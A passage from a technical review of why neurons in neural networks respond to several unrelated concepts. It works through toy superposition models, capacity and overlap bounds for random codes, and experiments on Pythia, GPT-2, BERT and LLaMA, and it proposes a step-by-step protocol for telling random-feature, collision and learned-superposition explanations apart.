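Elhage and colleagues studied this choice in an autoencoder similar to the one in *Incidental polysemanticity*, but with too few dimensions instead of too many. It compresses $n$ concepts into $m < n$ hidden dimensions and then tries to recover them:

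$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $d_i$ of concept $i$. Each concept is usually absent and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The loss is the average of $\sum_i I_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of concept $i$. The loss does not penalize activations.

The smallest case has two concepts and one dimension. For simplicity, each concept is 1 (present) with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. If the network stores only the first concept, it makes a squared error of 1 whenever the second is present, so the average error is $p$. It can instead give the concepts the weights $+1$ and $-1$, as in the benign collisions described earlier. The readout then fails only when both are present, with a squared error of 2, so the average error is $2p^2$. As Shi and colleagues show in this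 example, sharing the dimension gives a lower average error whenever $p$ is below one half.

This depends on the ReLU in the readout. The best linear readout leaves half the variance of each concept unexplained, no matter how rare the concepts are. The ReLU readout leaves a fraction $p/(1-p)$ unexplained, which is about 1% when $p = 0.01$.

Sharing fails when the concepts often occur together. If each concept is present with probability $p$ and both are present with probability $c$, sharing gives a loss of $2c$ and dropping one concept gives a loss of $p$. Sharing therefore gives the lower loss only if fewer than half of the inputs that contain one concept also contain the other.

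Importance matters as well. Suppose the concepts are independent again, and the second is $I$ times as important as the first. Sharing costs $(1+I)p^2$, dropping the second concept costs $Ip$, and dropping the first costs $p$. Sharing is the cheapest option when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} < I < \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At $p = 0.1$, this range runs from 0.11 to 9, and at $p = 0.01$ it widens to between 0.01 and 99. The network drops a second concept below the range and gives the whole dimension to one above it. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size across a grid of sparsity and importance values, they found the same three outcomes, with sharp transitions between them. In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath calculated the loss exactly for a version without the offset $b$ and found a fourth outcome. If both concepts are common and important, their weights can both settle near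 $1/\sqrt2$, so the network stores roughly their sum.

Larger networks behave similarly. When concepts were common, a network with five dimensions and 20 concepts of decreasing importance represented only the five most important, each in its own dimension. As concepts became rarer, the network also represented less important ones, in pairs with opposite directions, until every concept shared a dimension. In some networks, the concepts' directions formed triangles or pentagons. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are less than 90 degrees apart, so one concept causes a small false reading of its neighbours even when no other concept is present. The network learned negative offsets that suppress these readings.

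### From shared dimensions to mixed neurons

The hidden layer so far has no privileged basis, so to study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to it and trained networks with ten concepts and five neurons. When each concept was present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single concept. At somewhat lower frequencies, the three most important concepts each had their own neuron, while the next three shared the other two. When concepts were present at most 4% of the time, each corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every concept has a different pair, each neuron responds to four concepts.

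These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting. The task is also artificial, because a network that only has to copy its input gains nothing from a hidden ReLU and tends to find ways around it. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each concept, which can now be negative. This requires the ReLU, since

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

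The networks had 40 neurons and 100 concepts of decreasing importance. Without sharing, the neurons could handle only 20 concepts. When each concept was present 30% of the time, every neuron handled a single concept. At 3%, a few highly mixed neurons handled concepts of low importance, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly mixed. A network with too few neurons to handle every concept without sharing can therefore have both mixed and single-concept neurons in the same layer.

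Many of the mixed neurons had one large weight and several smaller ones. Elhage and colleagues note that this resembles language-model neurons that look interpretable when strongly activated and mixed when weakly activated. But the random Gaussian layer described earlier produces a similar pattern, so this resemblance doesn't favour learned superposition over the strict random features hypothesis.

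A shortage of neurons doesn't guarantee mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), as described by Shi and colleagues, trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rare concepts. When they used squared error as the loss, the network handled half the concepts and ignored the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, the network handled all 100. Each concept then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 concepts.

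### How much of a dimension does a concept get?

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* measures sharing by the fraction of a dimension that each concept occupies, its capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(d_i \cdot d_i)^2}{\sum_j (d_i \cdot d_j)^2}.$$

The sum in the denominator includes concept $i$ itself. A dropped concept has a capacity of 0, a concept at right angles to all others has 1, each concept in an opposite pair of equal length has $\tfrac12$, and each concept in a regular pentagon has $\tfrac25$.

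The capacities add up to at most $m$. To see why, suppose we arrange the dot products $d_i \cdot d_j$ in an $n \times n$ table, whose rows all lie in a subspace of at most $m$ dimensions. If we rescale row $i$ to length one, its $i$-th entry is $\sqrt{C_i}$. Let $p_i$ be the length of the unit vector along coordinate axis $i$ after projection onto the subspace. No unit vector in the subspace has an $i$-th entry larger than $p_i$, so $C_i \le p_i^2$. The $n$ values $p_i^2$ add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most $m$.

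Training has to divide this limited capacity among the concepts. At the optimum, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every concept that shares a dimension with others. A concept gets a full dimension if the same increase would still reduce the loss by more than that amount when the concept already has nearly all of one. It gets no capacity if even the first small increase would reduce the loss by less.

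The paper solves one model exactly. The network has to output $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of concept $i$, using $m$ neurons that each square a weighted sum of the inputs. The concepts are independent, with mean zero and variance one. With the best offset, the average loss is

$$L = (\kappa - 1)\sum_i \big(\lVert d_i\rVert^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i \ne j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2.$$

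The first term measures how far the network is from giving each concept the right weight, and the second measures interference. The kurtosis $\kappa$ is the average of $x_i^4$. It is 3 for a Gaussian variable and high for a variable that is usually near zero but occasionally far from it.

When $\kappa$ is exactly 3, both terms have a coefficient of 2. Minimising the loss then means finding the matrix of rank $m$ closest to a diagonal matrix with entries $v_i$, and one solution is to keep only the $m$ largest entries. When $\kappa$ is below 3, interference counts for relatively more, so each concept still gets a full dimension or nothing. When $\kappa$ is above 3, getting the weights right matters more than avoiding interference, and concepts with importance between $2\lambda/(\kappa-1)$ and $\lambda$ share dimensions, where $\lambda$ is a cut-off that makes the capacities add up to $m$.

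Sparsity raises kurtosis. If a concept is nonzero with probability $p$, and its nonzero values are uniformly distributed around zero, its kurtosis is $1.8/p$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 0.6. At $p = 0.1$ the kurtosis is 18, and concepts share if their importance is between about $0.12\lambda$ and $\lambda$. These numbers are specific to the quadratic model, but simulations with other activation functions also showed all-or-nothing allocation for common concepts and sharing for rare ones.

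The choice of model also affects how many concepts each neuron must mix. Elhage's autoencoder tends to divide its concepts into small groups, such as opposite pairs, and concepts in different groups don't interfere with each other. With a suitable rotation, each neuron then mixes only a few concepts. The quadratic model puts all the concepts that share dimensions into one large group, so its neurons mix many concepts no matter how the layer is rotated.

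### How good is a code that nobody trained?

Random directions already fit many concepts into a layer with little overlap. Suppose each direction has $m$ entries, each $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ at random. The dot product of two directions is then the average of $m$ random signs, and its square averages $1/m$. The chance that it exceeds $\mu$ in absolute size is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. Since there are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, the chance that any pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ is at most

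$$n^2 e^{-m\mu^2/2}.$$

If concepts are assigned random directions in a space with 1,000 dimensions, about 2,200 fit with at least 99% probability that no two overlap by more than 0.2. With 2,000 dimensions, nearly 50 million fit. This exponential growth is closely related to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result in geometry. Elhage and colleagues cite the growth as a reason to think superposition is plausible, but the calculation requires no training.

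Small overlaps can still add up when several concepts are active. If $s$ concepts are active, with strengths between $-1$ and 1, keeping every overlap below $\varepsilon/s$ ensures that each reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. A random code achieves this with a width on the order of $s^2 \log n/\varepsilon^2$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that no other code can do much better if the readout is linear and has to work for every combination of $s$ concepts. For a fixed error, the width must be at least on the order of

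$$\frac{s^2}{\log s}\,\log\frac{n}{s}.$$

When only a small fraction of the concepts are active at once, random directions are therefore within a factor of roughly $\log s$ of the best possible code.

The proof starts from a table of how strongly each concept affects each readout. The table's diagonal entries must be close to 1, but its rank is at most $m$. If $m$ is too small, every sufficiently large subset of concepts contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/s$. So many pairs then interfere that at least $2s$ concepts disturb the same readout, and at least $s$ of them push it in the same direction. An input with those $s$ concepts makes that readout wrong by more than $\varepsilon$.

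A readout that searches for the sparsest set of concepts consistent with the activations needs a width on the order of only $s \log(n/s)$, and random directions work for this readout too. By contrast, adding an offset and an activation function to a linear readout doesn't significantly improve on the linear bound. This is consistent with the two-concept example, where a ReLU helped a great deal, because Garg and colleagues require accuracy on every allowed input, including those with both concepts, whereas training minimises average error and can leave errors on rare inputs.

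Training can also reduce the average overlap, but not by much in a crowded layer. For directions of length one, the mean squared overlap can't be lower than

$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}.$$

The table compares this minimum with a random code in 100 dimensions. Its last column shows how much of the available capacity the random code uses.

| Concepts $n$ | Random code | Smallest possible | Capacity used by random code |
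|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 67 of 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 | 91 of 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 99 of 100 |

With 100 concepts per dimension, even a perfect arrangement lowers the average by only about 1%.

### What training adds

Training can do much more by controlling which concepts overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten dimensions on two sets of ten concepts, where concepts in the same set always appeared together. The network learned almost perpendicular directions for the concepts within each set, while directions from different sets overlapped.

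In a random code with ten dimensions, each pair of concepts has a mean squared overlap of 0.1. A concept therefore has a total squared overlap of about 0.9 with the nine others in its set and 1.0 with the ten in the other set. If the concepts within each set are exactly perpendicular to one another, the total within the set falls to 0 and the total with the other set is still 1.0. The learned code removes only the interference between concepts that are active together, but that interference causes most of the harm.

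Elhage and colleagues found a similar preference in smaller networks. Concepts that never occur together took opposite directions, so the output ReLU could remove the interference. Concepts that occur together took perpendicular directions if there was room. Otherwise, the network placed them side by side or merged them and stored roughly their sum.

A random layer with perpendicular inputs is equally likely to mix any pair of concepts. Learned superposition instead predicts that neurons mix concepts that seldom appear together, such as Korean text and HTTP requests. This prediction rules out few pairs of rare, unrelated concepts, because almost all such pairs seldom appear together. If several concepts are equally common, equally important and independent, swapping two of them doesn't change the loss. The random starting weights or noise in training must then determine which of them share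 a neuron, even though a shortage of neurons causes the mixing.

Training can also coordinate neurons so that one corrects another's errors. In one absolute-value network, a neuron read two concepts with weights of about 2 and $-\tfrac12$ and passed its output on to them with weights of $\tfrac12$ and 2. If the first concept is 1, the neuron outputs 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to the first output but an error of 4 to the second. If the second concept is $-1$, the neuron outputs $\tfrac12$, which adds the correct value of 1 to the second output and an error of only $\tfrac14$ to the first. A second neuron suppressed the large error by pushing the second output below zero, so the final ReLU set it to zero. Independent random weights would produce such a pair only by chance.

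In the experiment with 50 neurons and 100 concepts, a random-network baseline had 56 times the loss of the trained network. Training can therefore greatly improve how well a particular network computes with concepts, even though random directions are close to optimal for storing them in the worst case.

### Can the overlaps show that a code was learned?

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used average overlaps to explain why wider language models have lower loss. They trained a version of Elhage's autoencoder on concepts of unequal frequency and controlled the amount of sharing with weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights. With strong decay, the network represented only the most frequent concepts, and its loss depended on how often the others appeared. With negative decay, which pushes each direction towards length one, it represented nearly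 all the concepts. The loss then fell roughly as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions, though it fell faster when a few concepts were much more common than the rest.

Their explanation is that interference adds an error proportional to the squared overlap between directions, which averages about $1/m$ when many directions are spread evenly. Random directions have the same average. Shi and colleagues point out that the argument assumes a roughly even spread, which random directions also have.

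Closer inspection of the toy networks did reveal learning. The more frequent concepts had smaller overlaps than the rare ones, and their mean squared overlap was close to the theoretical minimum. Liu and colleagues also found that the angles between the frequent concepts' directions were much closer to equal than those between the random starting directions.

They then examined four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model's final layer has one direction for every token (a word or word fragment) it can output. The mean squared overlap of these directions fell roughly as $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on width fell as $1/m^{0.91}$. These results fit their account of superposition, but they don't show that training arranged the directions. The mean squared overlap would also fall as $1/m$ in an untrained final layer with random weights,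 and for 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, its smallest possible value is only 8% below that of random directions.

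## Which measurements tell the explanations apart?

Strict random features, incidental polysemanticity and learned superposition could each explain a mixed neuron in a finished network. They predict different results when a researcher changes the layer, the data or the starting weights. The table gives their predictions for a layer whose data contain a fixed number of concepts.

| Test | Strict random features | Incidental polysemanticity | Learned superposition |
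|---|---|---|---|
| Widening the layer | Same share of mixed neurons | Share falls as $1/m^2$, with some mixing left despite spare neurons | Mixing mostly ends once every concept can have a neuron |
| Making concepts rarer or less important | Same mixtures | Little change | Rare and unimportant concepts share neurons, while common and important ones get their own |
| Making two concepts occur together more often | Same mixtures | The pair separates if this happens early in training | The pair separates if there is room |
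| Retraining from another seed | Unrelated mixtures | Different pairs, in similar numbers | Similar amount of sharing, and some of the same pairs if the data favour them |
| Comparing selectivity before and after training | Almost no change | Most responses vanish, and the strongest starting ones survive | Large change |
| Counting recoverable concepts | About as many as before training | No more than there are neurons | More than there are dimensions |
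| Removing a neuron | Slight harm to many concepts | Loss of the two concepts on it | Partial harm to several concepts |

### Deciding which neurons are mixed

All of these tests need a way to score how much a neuron mixes concepts, and the most common one, looking at the examples that activate the neuron most, is unreliable. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in each of several datasets. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

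Two annotators then looked for patterns without knowing which sets of sentences were random. Both found a pattern for 80% of 25 neurons, 82% of 33 random directions and 14% of 29 random sets of sentences. Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

This result is narrow in scope because the "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final output. That output doesn't come straight from an activation function, so there was little reason to expect single coordinates to be special. The samples were also so small that the study could have missed a difference of about 20 percentage points.

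Two years later, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, made a similar comparison with neurons that do come after an activation function. They looked for neurons in the early layers of Pythia-1B that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to either word alone. The best single neurons identified these compounds more accurately than the best coordinates of a randomly rotated layer. So neurons differ from arbitrary directions, at least in those layers.

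They also found a neuron in Pythia-70M that fires for many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". But when they ran the model on ten billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Top examples can therefore make a mixed neuron look as if it responds to only one concept. Sampling inputs from the neuron's whole range of activity and from several datasets is safer.

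Shared word forms cause the opposite error. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) examined pairs of inputs that activated the same supposedly mixed neuron. When the inputs contained words with several meanings, about 57% of the pairs shared a word form. This figure covers only ambiguous words, and their correction reclassified far fewer neurons, so 57% is not the share of mixed neurons that are really word detectors.

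Using sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons doesn't solve the problem. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active for an ambiguous word responded to both of its senses, and in GPT-2 an autoencoder with four times as many latents did not lower that share. The influence of word form also weakens with depth, so some of the extra mixing a researcher finds in early layers may come from units that detect a word's form.

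### Widening the layer

A researcher can test the effect of width by training several copies of a network that differ only in the number of neurons in one layer. If input weights stay random, the share of mixed neurons shouldn't change. If mixing comes from collisions, a layer with $m$ neurons and $n$ concepts has an expected $n^2/4m$ mixed neurons, a share of $n^2/4m^2$, so doubling the width should cut the share to a quarter. If the network learns superposition, the share should drop more steeply around the point where there are as many neurons as concepts.

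However, a wider layer may represent more concepts. If $n$ doubles along with $m$, the ratio $n/m$ stays the same, and all three explanations predict that the share of mixed neurons will hardly change. This is a serious problem for tests on language models, because text contains many rare concepts that a wider layer could represent. Using artificial data with a known number of concepts avoids this problem.

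Gurnee and colleagues compared seven Pythia models with between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons in total. Some facts and contexts had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. For compound words and parts of speech, a linear probe needed about as many neurons in the small models as in the large ones. But the models also differ in depth and in the width of every layer, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the predictions.

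Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, added neurons to networks while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. They replaced each neuron with two or four copies, gave each copy a different part of the original inputs, deleted the smallest weights, and continued training. In one example, eight neurons had to detect whether all four inputs in at least one of eight groups were on. The original network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting the neurons so that each group's inputs stayed together raised this to 99.4%, while random splits gave 88.7%.

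Random splits therefore achieved about half the possible gain. They help by separating groups from each other. Kong and colleagues estimate that, with four inputs per group and a two-way split, two groups end up together on the same neuron about 128 times less often. But a random split can also break up a group. If each input goes to either copy at random, a neuron keeps a given group of four together with probability $\tfrac18$. About a third of the groups, $(7/8)^8$, would then be broken up on all eight original neurons.

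On images, random splits did about as well as splits based on estimated groups of related inputs. Kong and colleagues suspect their estimates missed the true groups, so this result isn't strong evidence that the choice of split is unimportant.

The gains were largest when neurons were scarce and shrank as the layer widened. In an image task, they shrank less if the number of classes grew with the width. We would expect this pattern if sharing hurts performance when neurons are scarce, and it partly answers a call by Lecomte and colleagues for research on how mixing affects performance. But the splitting happened late in training and would reduce sharing whatever had caused it, so the experiment shows that sharing can hurt accuracy but doesn't show that scarcity caused the sharing.

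### Changing the data

Learned superposition predicts that a concept's frequency and importance affect whether it gets its own neuron. A researcher can test this by making one concept ten times as common in the training data, or by multiplying its errors in the loss, and then checking whether it moves to its own neuron. Neither change can affect frozen random weights, and either should affect collisions only weakly if the two concepts seldom occur together. A researcher who makes a concept rarer also has to check that it is still recoverable, since the network may have stopped representing it.

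Gurnee and colleagues found a pattern in language models that fits learned superposition. Broad contexts, such as French text, Go code and US patents, seemed to have their own neurons, mostly in middle layers. Compound words, each of which matters for far fewer predictions, shared neurons in early layers. But the two groups differ in more than frequency and importance. Evidence that a text is French builds up gradually, while a compound word is either present or absent, and gradual features may be harder to represent on shared neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also stress that they can't prove a neuron has a single meaning, because it might respond to a second concept too rare to show up in the sample.

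How often concepts occur together should also affect whether they share a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when one concept is present and the network must avoid falsely detecting the other. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present and the network must detect both. If the concepts are rare and independent, simultaneous interference is much less common, but it discourages sharing more, because activation functions can suppress the small false readings that alternating interference causes. Two different two-word phrases can't both end at the same token, so they are ideal candidates to share a neuron.

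To test this, one can add training examples that contain two concepts that share a neuron and remove examples that contain only one of them, so that each concept stays as common as before. An easier test uses an existing network and compares how often concepts on the same neuron occur together with how often other pairs of equally common concepts do. If training separates concepts that occur together, pairs on the same neuron should occur together less often than the other pairs. This test needs a lot of data for rare concepts. In 100 million tokens, two independent concepts that each appear on 1% of tokens should occur together about 10,000 times. For two that each appear on 0.001% of tokens, the expected number is 0.01, so one would probably find no co-occurrences whether or not training separates such concepts.

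Sparse autoencoders could also bias this comparison. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that a latent mixes concepts because they often occur together, not because they are correlated. For example, two independent concepts that each appear in half of all inputs are uncorrelated but appear together in a quarter of inputs. If latents merge such concepts, someone who treats each latent as one concept will miss the pairs that occur together most often.

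### Retraining from another seed

Changing the random seed changes the starting weights, so mixtures that arise by chance should change too. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activity over 100 million tokens best matched its own. They then subtracted the score of the best match in a randomly rotated layer, to see how much the match depended on individual neurons.

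With a cut-off of 0.5 for this excess correlation, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) recurred. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 Small. Most of the recurring neurons had clear meanings, such as a letter, a comma in the previous position or a place in Canada.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) later followed five versions of GPT-2 Small during training. Recurring neurons made up 4.7% of all neurons a quarter of the way through training and 5.7% at three quarters, and over 80% of them persisted from one checkpoint to the next. Removing them changed the model's predictions far more than removing all the others. This result is surprising, since the others make up about 95% of the neurons, and it should be checked independently.

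Learned superposition can also produce neurons that don't recur across seeds, because different seeds can give different mixtures when swapping two concepts leaves the loss unchanged. So a neuron that doesn't recur wasn't necessarily produced by chance. A recurring neuron may also be partly mixed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that neurons that look like duplicates might respond to the same common concept but to different rare ones, which would hardly affect their correlation.

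Comparing pairs of concepts would be more informative than matching whole neurons. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 concepts, which form 499,500 pairs, and finds that 5,000 pairs share a neuron in each of two networks. If the pairs were independent, about

$$\frac{5{,}000^2}{499{,}500} \approx 50$$

would be common to both. Finding 500 would suggest that something in the data brings those concepts together. It would count against pure chance, though related meanings or overlapping inputs could also be responsible.

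Varying the starting weights and the order of the training data separately also helps. If the pairs of concepts that share a neuron change with the starting weights, the random start determined them, and if they change with the data order, noise during training did. Neither result shows whether the concepts had to share a neuron in the first place.

### Comparing neurons before and after training

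A direct test of the strict hypothesis is to measure how strongly each neuron responds to each concept before the first training step and again at the end of training. A high correlation between the two sets of measurements would be evidence that neurons keep the random mixtures they started with. The checkpoints that Nandan and colleagues used begin too late for this test.

In a deep network, a neuron's responses can change during training even if its own weights don't, because earlier layers change too. To test for this, researchers can pass the output of the trained earlier layers through the later layer's starting weights and compare the responses with those of the trained layer. If the responses match, any change during training came from the inputs, and the layer still applies its original random mixture.

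A low correlation rules out the strict hypothesis for that neuron, but it doesn't rule out collisions. A better measure for collisions is to rank the neurons by their starting weight for each concept, largest first, and record the rank of the neuron that the concept ends up on. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, the average rank would be close to 1 if concepts always ended up on the neuron with the largest starting weight, and about 500 if the starting weights had no influence. Learned superposition could also give a low average rank, because a large starting weight can give a neuron an advantage even when neurons are scarce. The average rank therefore measures the influence of the starting weights, not whether there were spare neurons.

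### Counting concepts

Overlapping directions don't prove that a layer has too few neurons for its features. Collisions in Lecomte's networks produced exactly opposite directions with thousands of neurons to spare, and random directions overlap slightly even when there are only a few of them.

Recovering more concepts than the layer has dimensions is stronger evidence of superposition, because some of the concepts' directions must then overlap however the layer is rotated. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as the case where the concepts' directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated type can recover each concept within a stated error.

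The type of decoder matters a great deal. Let $R_i^2$ be the share of concept $i$'s variance that the best linear readout explains. For uncorrelated concepts,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i^2 \le m.$$

If we rescale each concept to have variance one, uncorrelated concepts behave like unit vectors at right angles. A linear readout can capture only the part of each vector that lies in the space spanned by the $m$ neurons, and the squared lengths of those parts add up to at most $m$. With 1,000 neurons and 5,000 uncorrelated concepts, linear readouts therefore explain at most 20% of the variance on average. Recovering all 5,000 accurately requires a nonlinear step, such as a threshold after each readout.

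But a threshold makes the count easy to inflate. If a layer represents 50 yes-or-no concepts, a readout can add any two of them and check whether the sum exceeds 1.5. This detects all 1,225 pairs, even if the layer computed none of them. The count must therefore include only concepts that are independent, not combinations of one another. Counting a sparse autoencoder's latents instead can also inflate the count, because the autoencoder may split one concept into several latents.

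If a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, collisions between concepts with plenty of spare neurons can't be the whole explanation. Random weights still could be, because random directions can also represent more concepts than there are dimensions. Researchers therefore need to compare the number of concepts with the number in the same layer before training. A low count doesn't establish that the layer had spare neurons, because the researcher's list may leave out many concepts.

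Gurnee and colleagues showed that three mixed neurons in Pythia-1B together separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed. But they tested only 21 compound words, far fewer than the 8,192 neurons in each layer. They argue that the models must represent more concepts than they have neurons, because text contains so many names, facts and phrases. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many concepts any one layer represents.

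As further evidence, they pointed to large input weights and strongly negative offsets. Their reasoning starts with $n$ concepts, only one of which is present at a time, spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions. Suppose a ReLU readout must give 1 for the right concept and 0 for the others. The radius $r$ of the circle and the offset $b$ then have to satisfy

$$r^2 = \frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}, \qquad b = -r^2\cos(2\pi/n).$$

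Five concepts need a radius of 1.2 and an offset of $-0.45$, while fifty need a radius of about 11 and an offset of about $-126$ because neighbouring concepts are much closer together. The Pythia models showed the combination of large weights and negative offsets most strongly in roughly the first quarter of their layers.

Gurnee and colleagues called this evidence suggestive, and their 2024 study weakened it. In that study, the neurons that recurred across seeds tended to have large weights and strongly negative offsets, and most of them were easy to interpret. Large weights and negative offsets can therefore indicate a selective neuron as well as a mixed one. A random layer with a high threshold also has negative offsets.

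### Removing a neuron

Removing one neuron from a random layer typically has little effect, because each readout typically averages over many neurons. With 1,000 neurons and the readout for pairs of concepts described earlier, it typically changes a reading of 1 by about 0.003. After a collision in Lecomte's model, one neuron carries two whole concepts, so removing it destroys both. Learned superposition usually falls between these extremes. In the network that computed 100 concepts with 50 neurons, each concept used at least five neurons, so removing one neuron should partly damage the concepts that depend on it, typically ten or more.

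To run the test, researchers hold the neuron's output constant and measure the increase in loss separately for inputs that contain each concept. Holding it at its average is usually better than setting it to zero, because the rest of the network may rarely receive a zero from that neuron. Other neurons may compensate for the change and hide the neuron's normal role.

Network size also affects how much the loss rises when a neuron is removed. When Gurnee and colleagues set one French-text neuron to zero in Pythia-70M, the loss on French text rose by 8%, while other text was nearly unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one such neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. So a small effect doesn't show that a neuron is a random mixture, and researchers need to look at how the harm is distributed across concepts.

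Removing neurons can also help show whether they respond to a concept or to a word form. Ait Hou and Hwa removed GPT-2 neurons that were selective for one sense of an ambiguous word. Removing the neurons selective for one of the word's two senses raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.62 on sentences that used that sense and by 0.10 on sentences that used the other. Removing neurons that responded equally to both senses had little effect on either kind of sentence.

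Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that a neuron's outputs for different concepts often fall in different ranges. When they silenced the neurons most active for one concept, the model also got worse at recognising others. Silencing those neurons only when their outputs fell within the target concept's typical range reduced this side effect by up to 25 percentage points. The technique could help show which of a neuron's responses the network uses. However, the neurons they studied were coordinates of a transformer's hidden state, where mixing may need no special explanation.

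### A protocol for one layer

Suppose a network with a hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons is trained on artificial data containing 800 independent concepts, and retraining it takes little compute. A researcher finds that 160 of the neurons mix unrelated concepts and wants to know why.

1. **Check the score.** Measure each neuron's response to every concept over its full range of activity, on data not used for training. With text, use several datasets and vary the words that express each concept.

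2. **Compare with the starting weights.** Pass the trained network's inputs through the layer's original weights. If most of the 160 neurons have nearly the same responses as before training, the strict hypothesis is the leading explanation. If the correlations are near zero, rule it out for those neurons and record the starting rank of each concept's final neuron.

3. **Count the concepts.** Train a readout with a threshold for each of the 800 concepts, and do the same for the untrained layer. The data contain fewer concepts than the layer has neurons, so a shortage can't force the mixing here. Check the angles between the concepts' directions as well. If they are all close to 90 degrees, a rotation may explain the mixing.

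4. **Change the width.** Retrain with 200, 400, 2,000 and 4,000 neurons, using several seeds for each. The strict hypothesis predicts that about 16% of neurons will be mixed at every width. Lecomte's formula gives 16% at 1,000 neurons, 4% at 2,000 and 1% at 4,000. Its factor of one quarter may not hold in a ReLU layer, so the rate of decline is more informative than the exact numbers. Learned superposition predicts heavy mixing at 200 and 400 neurons if the concepts are rare enough, and little at 1,000 or more. If mixing is heavy in the narrow layers and then declines gradually beyond 800 neurons, both scarcity and collisions may be at work.

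5. **Change the data.** Choose some pairs that share a neuron and make them occur together more often from the start of training, keeping each concept's overall frequency the same. Use the same starting weights, and leave other pairs alone for comparison. If only the chosen pairs separate, the original sharing depended on how rarely they occurred together. In other runs, change the frequency or importance of single concepts.

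6. **Change the starting weights and data order separately.** Count how many pairs share a neuron in both of two networks, and compare this with the number expected by chance.

7. **Remove the mixed neurons one at a time.** Measure the damage to each of the 800 concepts. If exactly two concepts disappear each time, collisions are the likely cause. If many concepts suffer slightly, each one is spread over many neurons, and the comparison with the starting weights has to show whether training arranged them.

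Retraining a large language model may cost too much. The researcher can still score neurons, remove them and count concepts, and can compare neurons before and after training if someone saved the starting weights. These measurements could rule out the strict hypothesis or show that the layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. They couldn't show that neurons were spare, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts in ordinary text.

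## Do networks with random weights look like trained ones?

If a test gives the same result on a network with random weights as on a trained one, that result is not evidence that training organised the trained network. Researchers have used linear probes and sparse autoencoders to compare whole language models with randomised copies. Neither tool measures single neurons, so the results are only indirect evidence about polysemantic neurons.

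### Reading arbitrary XORs from LLaMA

As shown earlier, a wide layer of random ReLU neurons makes combinations of two concepts readable even if nothing uses those combinations. If something similar happens in language models, a linear probe should be able to read the XOR of two unrelated concepts.

In 2024, a researcher tested this on LLaMA-2-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, and Hänni and colleagues later discussed the result. The data were 1,500 statements that placed a city in a country, correctly or incorrectly, and 1,500 negated versions. Half the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The researcher trained the probes on the model's layer 14 activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the statements, and tested them on the rest.

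One probe had to detect whether a statement began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. This XOR has no obvious use in predicting text. (By contrast, the XOR of "contains 'not'" and "is true" indicates whether the city really is in the country.) A readout with access only to the two separate concepts can reach 75% accuracy by treating XOR as OR, which is right for three of the four combinations. The probe's accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect.

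To test whether chance could explain this, the researcher shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys the structure learned in training. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" in the shuffled network, but their accuracy on the XOR of the two did not exceed 75%. The researcher took this as evidence against chance. They tentatively suggested instead that a trained model computes many useful quantities, some of which may happen to correlate with a combination of the two concepts, and that a probe could add up these weak signals.

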